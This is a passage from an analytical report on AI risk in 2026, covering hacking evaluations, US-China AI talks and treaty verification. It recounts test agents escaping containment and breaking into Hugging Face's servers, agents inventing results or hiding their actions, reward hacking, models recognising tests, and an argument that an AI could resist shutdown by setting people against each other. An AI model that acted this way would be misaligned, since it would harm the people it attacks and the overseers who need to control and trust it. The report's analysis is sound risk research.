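| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs are a small sample, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time. This result applies to only one network. One run against each of twelve different networks would have been more informative.

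The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore cautions that the result does not mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

The safeguards matter a lot for what customers can do with a model. They matter less inside an AI company, where developers test models without them, or after a thief copies a model. The lack of defenders seems more important. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours, and a competent security team might have caught the intruder in that time. It is hard to know how much the setup error helped. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if it had the same head start, the error did not make the network easy.

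AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. By OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is fairly good evidence of the second ability, but a single simulated network is not enough to establish the first.

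*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI model.

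Real-world attacks have increased more slowly than these scores. In September, attacks had still not risen to match the record number of security fixes that software makers were issuing (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap models that anyone can download. Three weeks earlier, the agency's head, Richard Horne, had said that AI had not created new ways to attack, but could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

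In July, AISI found that recent downloadable models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, people could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by about mid-2027, and OpenAI's safeguards would not apply to it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents in OpenAI's July incident broke into networks without being asked to, which a model that can do so on request might never do. Hugging Face, one of the companies they attacked, hosts AI models and data sets for other developers.

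OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable prototype that it did not intend to release. The agents that got out went looking for solutions to the test, which they thought Hugging Face might store. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving notes for each other on an internal server, and some reach the internet |
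| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents probing the network, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the server |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents use another flaw to reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
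| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and begins containment |

The agents gained administrator-level access to a group of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in an outside investigation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most about 3.5 per cent of the total. When a developer runs this many agents at once, even a small share of them can carry out a serious attack.

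The outside investigators depended on OpenAI for access. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's text in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR (2026) adds that OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. The investigators and OpenAI agree on the main events, so there is little reason to doubt that those events happened.

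How alarming the attack was depends partly on how easily OpenAI could have prevented it. Its staff had a warning two weeks beforehand and did not stop the test. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the attack, but these agents were running without it. This suggests an ordinary security failure, which a company can fix. But agents found another way out the day after testing resumed, even though OpenAI had just made repairs.

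One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The warning is useful because the agents left a record that people could study, and a more capable system might leave less of one.

A model that fails a hard test can still do damage outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet it took part in breaking into a real company, although the prototype carried out most of the attack.

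### Other agents that broke the rules

In May 2026, before the attack, METR published a study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by inventing results or trying to hide what they had done. The count leaves out tasks the agents completed without trouble, so it shows that agents at several companies behave this way but not how often.

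AISI had its own incident during a hacking test. It gave agents internet access, and in a small number of runs they took action against real people and organisations. Even a government body whose job is to test dangerous models had underestimated what they might do. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest hacking tests and restarted most testing around the end of September.

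Some of these cases are less worrying than they sound. On 29 July, OpenAI models attacked a real website during a test run by Irregular. According to CyberScoop, a faulty setup had given them internet access, and they treated the site as part of the exercise. They were doing what the testers had asked, but to the wrong target. This explanation fits the Hugging Face case less well, because the agents in that case exploited a previously unknown flaw to get past controls meant to contain them.

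Many of the incidents have a simpler explanation. Developers reward models during training for completing tasks, and a model can sometimes get the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. This explanation does not reassure the marchers much, since an agent that breaks into a company for a test score could do something worse for a bigger goal.

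In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence that the problem is not already going away, though one evaluation of one company's models does not establish a general trend.

### Whether anyone would notice

Developers often monitor an AI model by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that this is getting harder because models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their written reasoning shows. AISI also says that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

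Models can also recognise tests. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said in November that systems already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator appears to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise the test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and that safe models always pass. If the test catches 90 per cent of unsafe models, a pass reduces the chance that the new model is unsafe to about 1 per cent. If unsafe models usually recognise the test and it catches only 30 per cent of them, a pass reduces that chance to only about 7 per cent.

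Christiano also argued that a capable system could resist a shutdown by setting people against each other. If a government tried to switch it off, the public might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. The argument is plausible, but nobody has observed this happening. In July, OpenAI began containing its agents within a day of noticing them, which is some evidence that people can still correct today's systems, though rather late.

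### Weaker evidence in biology

The evidence of danger is weaker for biological weapons, which people who warn about AI often mention. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The researchers had registered their analysis plan before they knew who had received help, which makes it hard to pick a convenient result afterwards.

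Leading models already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues point out that such tests don't measure the manual skills that laboratory work requires, or whether a novice knows what to ask. Claims of danger based only on written tests therefore call for caution. This concern applies less to hacking, where a model can do the whole job on a computer.

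The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If its 153 participants were split into two equal groups and 10 per cent succeeded without AI, AI help would have had to raise that to about 27 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and did not test how much AI can help trained biologists.

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that a much newer model, its own Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biology, which concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The blogger thezvi agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that already exist. The company has an interest in favourable results, but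 its treatment of Opus 5.5 suggests that its tests can produce unfavourable ones.

### What experts expect

Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in the week of the Paris march. He began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions, and that people could no longer stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

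A few days later, he put the chance of superintelligence that could overthrow a government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was estimating the chance that AI would be able to overthrow a government, not that it would do so. He also thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Christiano's warning carries some weight because he used to be more optimistic. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which gives him better access to information but ties him to one of the companies in the race.

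Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC in September that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". At the Toronto lectures, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026). *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported on 20 November that Hinton was comparing AI systems to alien beings.

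Hinton and Christiano are unusually worried, so their views don't represent the whole field. The best-known large survey is from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading conferences. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. The survey predates all the tests and incidents above, and people who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects.

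The International AI Safety Report aims to summarise research rather than poll researchers. About 30 countries decided to create it after a 2023 summit in Britain, modelling it on the UN's climate panel, according to *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The February 2026 edition, which came out before the Hugging Face attack and the Zero Energy test, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working on their own.

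### The sceptics' reasons

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. They think an AI system's power depends on the access people give it as well as on its intelligence. Companies take years to adopt new technology, and they are unlikely to put a system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable in less important work. Dangerous faults should therefore show up early, while they are easy to fix.

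This is a good description of how a hospital or a bank might behave, but it fits AI companies less well, because they use their newest models first and have strong reasons to hurry. In July, the agents also took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security measures would have stopped the attack, and OpenAI's account partly supports this.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is sceptical for a different reason. He has long argued that language models do not understand the physical world well enough to reach human-level intelligence, and that engineers could build later systems with fixed goals and limits. The Zero Energy results do not refute this, because hacking happens entirely on computers. But a system might be able to do enormous damage through networks without understanding the physical world well.

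### Why the same facts lead to different conclusions

None of these tests or incidents measures the probability that a future system will escape control. No system has done so yet, so there is no past rate to work from, and there is no accepted theory for calculating the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI were therefore too unreliable to guide policy. They may be right about the exact numbers, but governments still have to decide what to do, and ignoring the risk amounts to guessing that it is close to zero.

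A simple calculation shows how two people can accept every fact above and still be far apart. The numbers are invented, and each one assumes that the steps to its left have already happened:

| | AI gains the abilities | It acts against people | They fail to stop it | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worried person | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Doubtful person | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |

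If the Zero Energy test convinces both people to raise their estimate that AI will gain the abilities to 90 per cent, the results become 22.5 per cent for the worried person and 0.9 per cent for the doubtful one, still a 25-fold difference. If the incidents of 2026 then persuade the doubtful person to accept 50 per cent in the second column, their result rises to 4.5 per cent. The remaining gap comes entirely from their different estimates of whether people could stop such a system, the question on which there is the least evidence.

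How people interpret the Hugging Face attack depends on how they expect AI to improve. Those who expect gradual progress will see it as the kind of failure that teaches engineers what to fix, while those who expect a sudden jump will worry that the fixes work only on systems weak enough to get caught.

Values also affect L, the expected loss in the game between two countries. Someone who gives great weight to future generations may favour a halt even at the doubtful person's risk estimate of 0.5 per cent. Another person who puts the risk at 5 per cent may still oppose a halt because stronger AI might help to cure diseases.

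## Could the United States and China agree on a stop and check it?

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had agreed to slow down. Even if both wanted to stop, each would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a secret training run as large as those behind today's frontier models. Smaller runs are much easier to hide, and better training methods allow them to produce more powerful models every year.

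### From the first talks to the September agreement

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2024. It produced no major substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. They did not hold another for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

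Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Informal contacts came first. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to the news site Domino Theory.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump played down expectations during the visit, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

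The visit still produced two agreements on AI, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists together as the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The governments set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House's wording was almost the same. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the main difference is that the American one has "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese ministry evidently didn't feel bound by that. The difference would matter if the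 two countries had to define superintelligence in a treaty.

Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

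In OpenAI's July incident, the company took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to link it to its own agents, and a government can only pass on what it knows. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that both countries need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Without them, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

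### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

The United States had modest aims for the November summit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the Paris march, ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

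Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, five days after the march. What they agreed on AI has to be pieced together from three accounts:

| Account | What it contains on AI |
| --- | --- |
| Trump, to NBC, 19 November | Both leaders have a strong interest in the subject and favour at least "minimum guardrails" |
| Chinese state media, 19 November | Xi wants the two countries to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control; Trump wants more cooperation on "super intelligence" |
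| Bessent, to CNBC, 20 November | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

Trump said he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A guardrail could therefore be anything from a shared test for biological weapons to a promise of further talks.

The military agreement is a little more specific. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of major military actions. The second wording would leave out a drone choosing a single target. He also didn't explain what a human has to do to be involved, so an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute could count as involved.

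Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more weapons but is less clear about who decides.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. It therefore contains no public promise on either that China could later be held to. The omission doesn't show that the Americans made them up, since official summaries of such meetings leave a lot out.

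### Two positions on global rules

At the same summit, Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). He could still want a few guardrails with China, because a bilateral understanding gives no authority to an international body, but a treaty with inspectors would be much harder to reconcile with his position.

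Xi sounded closer to the marchers' position. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

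However, Wang was talking about developing AI well, and neither he nor Xi proposed a halt. China is behind in the race and would lose less from common rules than the United States would, so it gives up little by calling for them. Washington could find out whether China is serious by offering it a specific limit, but has not done so.

The result of the summit falls far short of what the marchers asked for:

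| What the marchers wanted | Position after Shenzhen |
| --- | --- |
| The United States and China act together | Partly met: they have a dialogue and an agreed incident channel |
| A binding treaty | Not met: officials described understandings, with no known treaty text |
| A stop to the AI race | Not met: no halt, slowdown or limit on training |
| An international agreement | Not met: the understandings are bilateral, and Trump opposes global rules |

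Any treaty would also need verification, which the organisers' call left open, and nothing the two governments announced provides for it.

The part that was met can't be credited to the march. The leaders had agreed on the dialogue in May and on the channel in September, and Bessent described the plans for Shenzhen four days before the march. Trump used his phrase about guardrails afterwards, but there is no sign that he or Xi had heard of the march.

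Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would be their next opportunity to agree on a stop.

### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the meeting, the United States made it harder for China to use American chips. It had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the new rule requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements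 because the US government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains. Bessent's department was therefore preparing talks on shared AI risks while drafting a measure to hold China back. The Treasury may see no contradiction, but Beijing has to judge whether a proposed limit on training is a safety measure or another export control.

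The controls can make verification both easier and harder. If China has fewer American chips, there are fewer to count, and a rule that makes data centres name their customers is a small step towards the register a treaty would need. But the controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, for which the United States has no sales records. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it may buy under licence, as it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, an agreement reached soon would be easier to check than one reached after China has caught up.

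### What outsiders can count

Verification starts with hardware, because large training runs need a lot of it. A treaty body would first ask each country to declare what AI chips it has and where they are. It could check the declaration against sales records and factory output. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, their memory or the machines that print them, so inspectors would have only a few factories to watch.

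A large data centre needs a big building, a high-capacity power connection and cooling equipment, all of which satellite images or grid records can reveal. The amount of power sets a rough limit on how much training can happen inside.

A short calculation shows how large a secret project would have to be. Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100 chips would need a week for 10²² operations implies about 10¹⁵ operations per chip per second. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included. A run lasting six months would then need:

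| Size of the run | H100 chips | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations | 63 | 0.09 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 630 | 0.9 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 6,300 | 9 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 63,000 | 90 megawatts |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest models of 2025 took several times 10²⁶ operations to train. Ninety megawatts is about what 75,000 American homes use. A government could hide a power draw of that size inside an existing industrial site, but it would have to explain the power lines and the heat. Nine megawatts is much easier to pass off as a factory or an ordinary data centre. At the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, 10²⁴ operations, the whole project would fit in one room and satellites couldn't detect it.

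Newer chips do more computation per unit of power, so these figures are too high for a country that has them. A slower run would also need fewer chips. A government willing to wait two years could do the 10²⁶ run with about 1,600 chips.

### How to check what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing, and under a treaty most of them could still legally run existing models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check large-scale development. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

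A trusted server can help to verify where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. That is precise enough to show that a chip registered in Texas hasn't been moved to Shanghai, but not to identify the building it is in.

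Checking the computation itself is harder. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer gives inspectors a record of the training, including the data and settings. The inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether the results match the fingerprints. A fingerprint that matches no declared run would be evidence of a hidden run.

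Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a country secretly used 1 per cent of its declared chips for forbidden training, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of catching the misuse of 0.1 per cent, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000. This works only for chips on the register, and only if the check on each chip is reliable.

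The check also has to protect secrets. A company won't hand its models to a rival country, so inspectors would have to do their reruns on sealed equipment that both governments trust. Such trust is scarce. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that the chips had them. A treaty would need roughly those functions. Devices attached from outside may be more acceptable, because both countries could build and inspect them together.

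Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually work, with enough overlap that verification would still hold if one failed. But they caution that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. A treaty signed soon would have to rely mostly on inspectors, satellites and spies, or on switching chips off.

### What a country could hide

The obvious gap is chips that are never registered. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were all as good as H100s and gathered in one place, they could complete the 10²⁷ run above in under three months, though in practice they were probably scattered among many buyers. The width of the range shows how little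 the United States knew about its own chip exports while it was trying to control them.

Training also no longer has to happen in one building. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread across three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb. The method works over slow internet connections because each site trains alone for a while before sharing its results.

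The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Four such clusters, working together for six months, could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 400 clusters, costing about $200 million at 2025 prices, and spreading the work across them would make it less efficient. A government could easily afford that, but it would have more trouble buying the chips without a supplier noticing.

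Inspectors would also have difficulty telling training from ordinary use. When developers train a model by rewarding good answers, most of the computation goes into generating those answers, as it does when customers use the model. A data centre could therefore pass off forbidden training as legal use unless inspectors could track what happened to the answers.

### How falling training costs weaken a limit

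Scher and colleagues estimate that better training methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds a year, but this figure is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar central estimate, a halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, four years of progress would reduce the 400 clusters needed for a 10²⁶ run to six. At the slow end of the range it would still take 37, and at the fast end less than one.

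Governments could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but it would then cover more and more ordinary computers. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would be the hardest part for inspectors to check, since an idea can fit on a sheet of paper. Because AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research, inspectors would also have fewer human researchers to interview.

The problem may be smaller than these estimates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the innovations separately. Earlier work had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but most of the innovations together explained less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from one change in model design whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If future gains also depend on scale, a ban on large runs would deny cheats much of the benefit and stay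 effective for longer. Nobody knows whether they will, because the next big design change may work differently.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

Supporters of a treaty often point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals while still preparing for war with each other. In 1972 they capped their missile launchers without allowing any inspectors in. Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the counting. Inspections on the ground came with the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. This history shows that rivals can start with limits they can check from a distance and add more intrusive checks later.

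Chips also resemble enriched uranium in that both are essential to a dangerous product, very hard to make and produced in few places. A country that knows how to build a nuclear weapon or an advanced AI can still fail because it lacks the uranium or the chips.

Several Chinese and American experts favor more limited cooperation. Teng, quoted by China Daily, notes that Washington and Moscow cooperated on reducing nuclear risk while competing fiercely, and suggests confining AI cooperation to shared dangers such as cybercrime and attacks by non-state groups. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises and exchanges on safety testing. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the regular talks between the American and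 Chinese militaries about encounters at sea as their model. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

All of these would manage the race without stopping it. They might still help a later treaty, because officials who had spent years comparing test results would at least share a vocabulary.

### Where it fails

A stop would cost both economies far more than scrapping missiles did, because AI chips, unlike missiles, have thousands of uses and earn companies a great deal of money. It would also be harder to check, because inspectors can recognise a missile by sight, but a rack of chips looks the same whatever it is computing.

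Nuclear material also leaves physical traces, such as particles of enriched uranium that inspectors can find on a wall years later, and it can't be copied. But a finished AI model is a file that someone can copy onto a few drives and carry out of the country. Once that happens, shutting down the data centre that made it achieves very little.

The most important difference between an AI treaty and the nuclear treaties is how much a small violation matters. During the Cold War each side had thousands of warheads, so hiding 20 more would not have let it win a war. Some people expect a lead of a few months in AI to be decisive. If they are right, an AI treaty needs much better verification than the nuclear treaties did. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as sceptics expect, verification as good as that of the nuclear treaties might be enough, but there would also be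 less reason for a treaty.

The political record is also discouraging. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that contained no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes. China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. But it accepts international inspections under the chemical weapons ban, so it doesn't object to inspections in principle.

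### Would one of them cheat?

Opponents of a treaty expect China to sign and then carry on in secret. They often cite chip smuggling as proof, and Tang mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling is good evidence that people in China can get round American controls, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government would break a treaty, because it never agreed to those controls.

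Biological weapons are a better precedent for the pessimists. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban, which had no inspections, and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's real scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

China also has reasons to distrust the United States, which left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 even though international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. The United States also has the most advanced AI companies and large intelligence agencies with their own data centres, which it would be very reluctant to open to Chinese inspectors.

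Supporters of a treaty reply that imperfect verification is enough if it catches violations that matter early enough for the other side to respond. The IAEA already works this way. It counts eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, as a significant quantity, and aims to detect the loss of that much within one month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal is one year.

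The equivalent period for AI depends on how long a secret run takes. Suppose it takes six months and the other side has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each month. The chance of discovery before the run ends is then 74 per cent. But if sanctions or sabotage need two months to take effect, the other side must discover the run within the first four months to stop it, and the chance of that is 59 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance each month, the four-month figure would be 34 per cent.

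Whether 59 per cent is enough to deter a government from cheating depends on what it expects from AI. A government that fears losing control of AI has little to gain by cheating and would probably be put off, but one that thinks the winner will dominate the world might accept those odds.

Whistleblowers can raise the odds of detecting a secret project. If 500 people work on one and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.05 per cent, the total drops to 22 per cent. The Soviet programme suggests that each person's chance can be nearer the lower figure, or well below it, when workers are frightened or loyal. Asylum for whistleblowers would help, but an AI project could need fewer people as its systems take over more of the work, leaving fewer who might reveal it.

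A country could also leave the treaty openly and switch its legal data centres to training within days, whereas a country that has given up its missiles would have to build new ones. Inspectors would notice at once, but the other country could do little in that time except start training too. Negotiators could lengthen the warning time by storing some chips under seal, or by wiring data centres so that chips can run models but can't exchange data fast enough for large training runs. Both measures would make the legal uses of AI more expensive, and the second is already becoming less effective as developers spread training across distant sites.

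## Can marches of this size change policy?

Large protests have sometimes changed elections and laws, but there is very little evidence about marches of a few hundred people. The Paris march almost certainly had no effect on what Trump and Xi agreed five days later. A march can also influence policy more slowly, by getting a subject into the news, changing public opinion, recruiting organisers, putting pressure on officials, or encouraging people inside governments and companies who already agree. Among these effects, recruitment has the best evidence for small marches.

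### Rain and the Tea Party rallies

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people tend to protest where opinion is already moving their way. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by comparing counties that had a similar usual chance of rain but different weather on the day of a protest. They studied the rallies of 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, when between 440,000 and 810,000 people turned out for the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Among these counties, rain that day was effectively random, and a tenth of an inch roughly halved turnout.

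Counties that stayed dry had about 13 per cent more local organisers the next year, and about twice as many people at the 2010 rallies. They also gave the Republicans more votes in that year's congressional elections. Rain reduced rally attendance by 0.082 per cent of a county's population and Republican votes by about 1.04 per cent, which works out to about 13 lost votes for each missing protester. As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and no other date produced as large a combined effect.

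This doesn't mean that each protester persuaded 13 people. A rally without rain may also have had better speeches and more cameras, and its new organisers had a year and a half to find voters.

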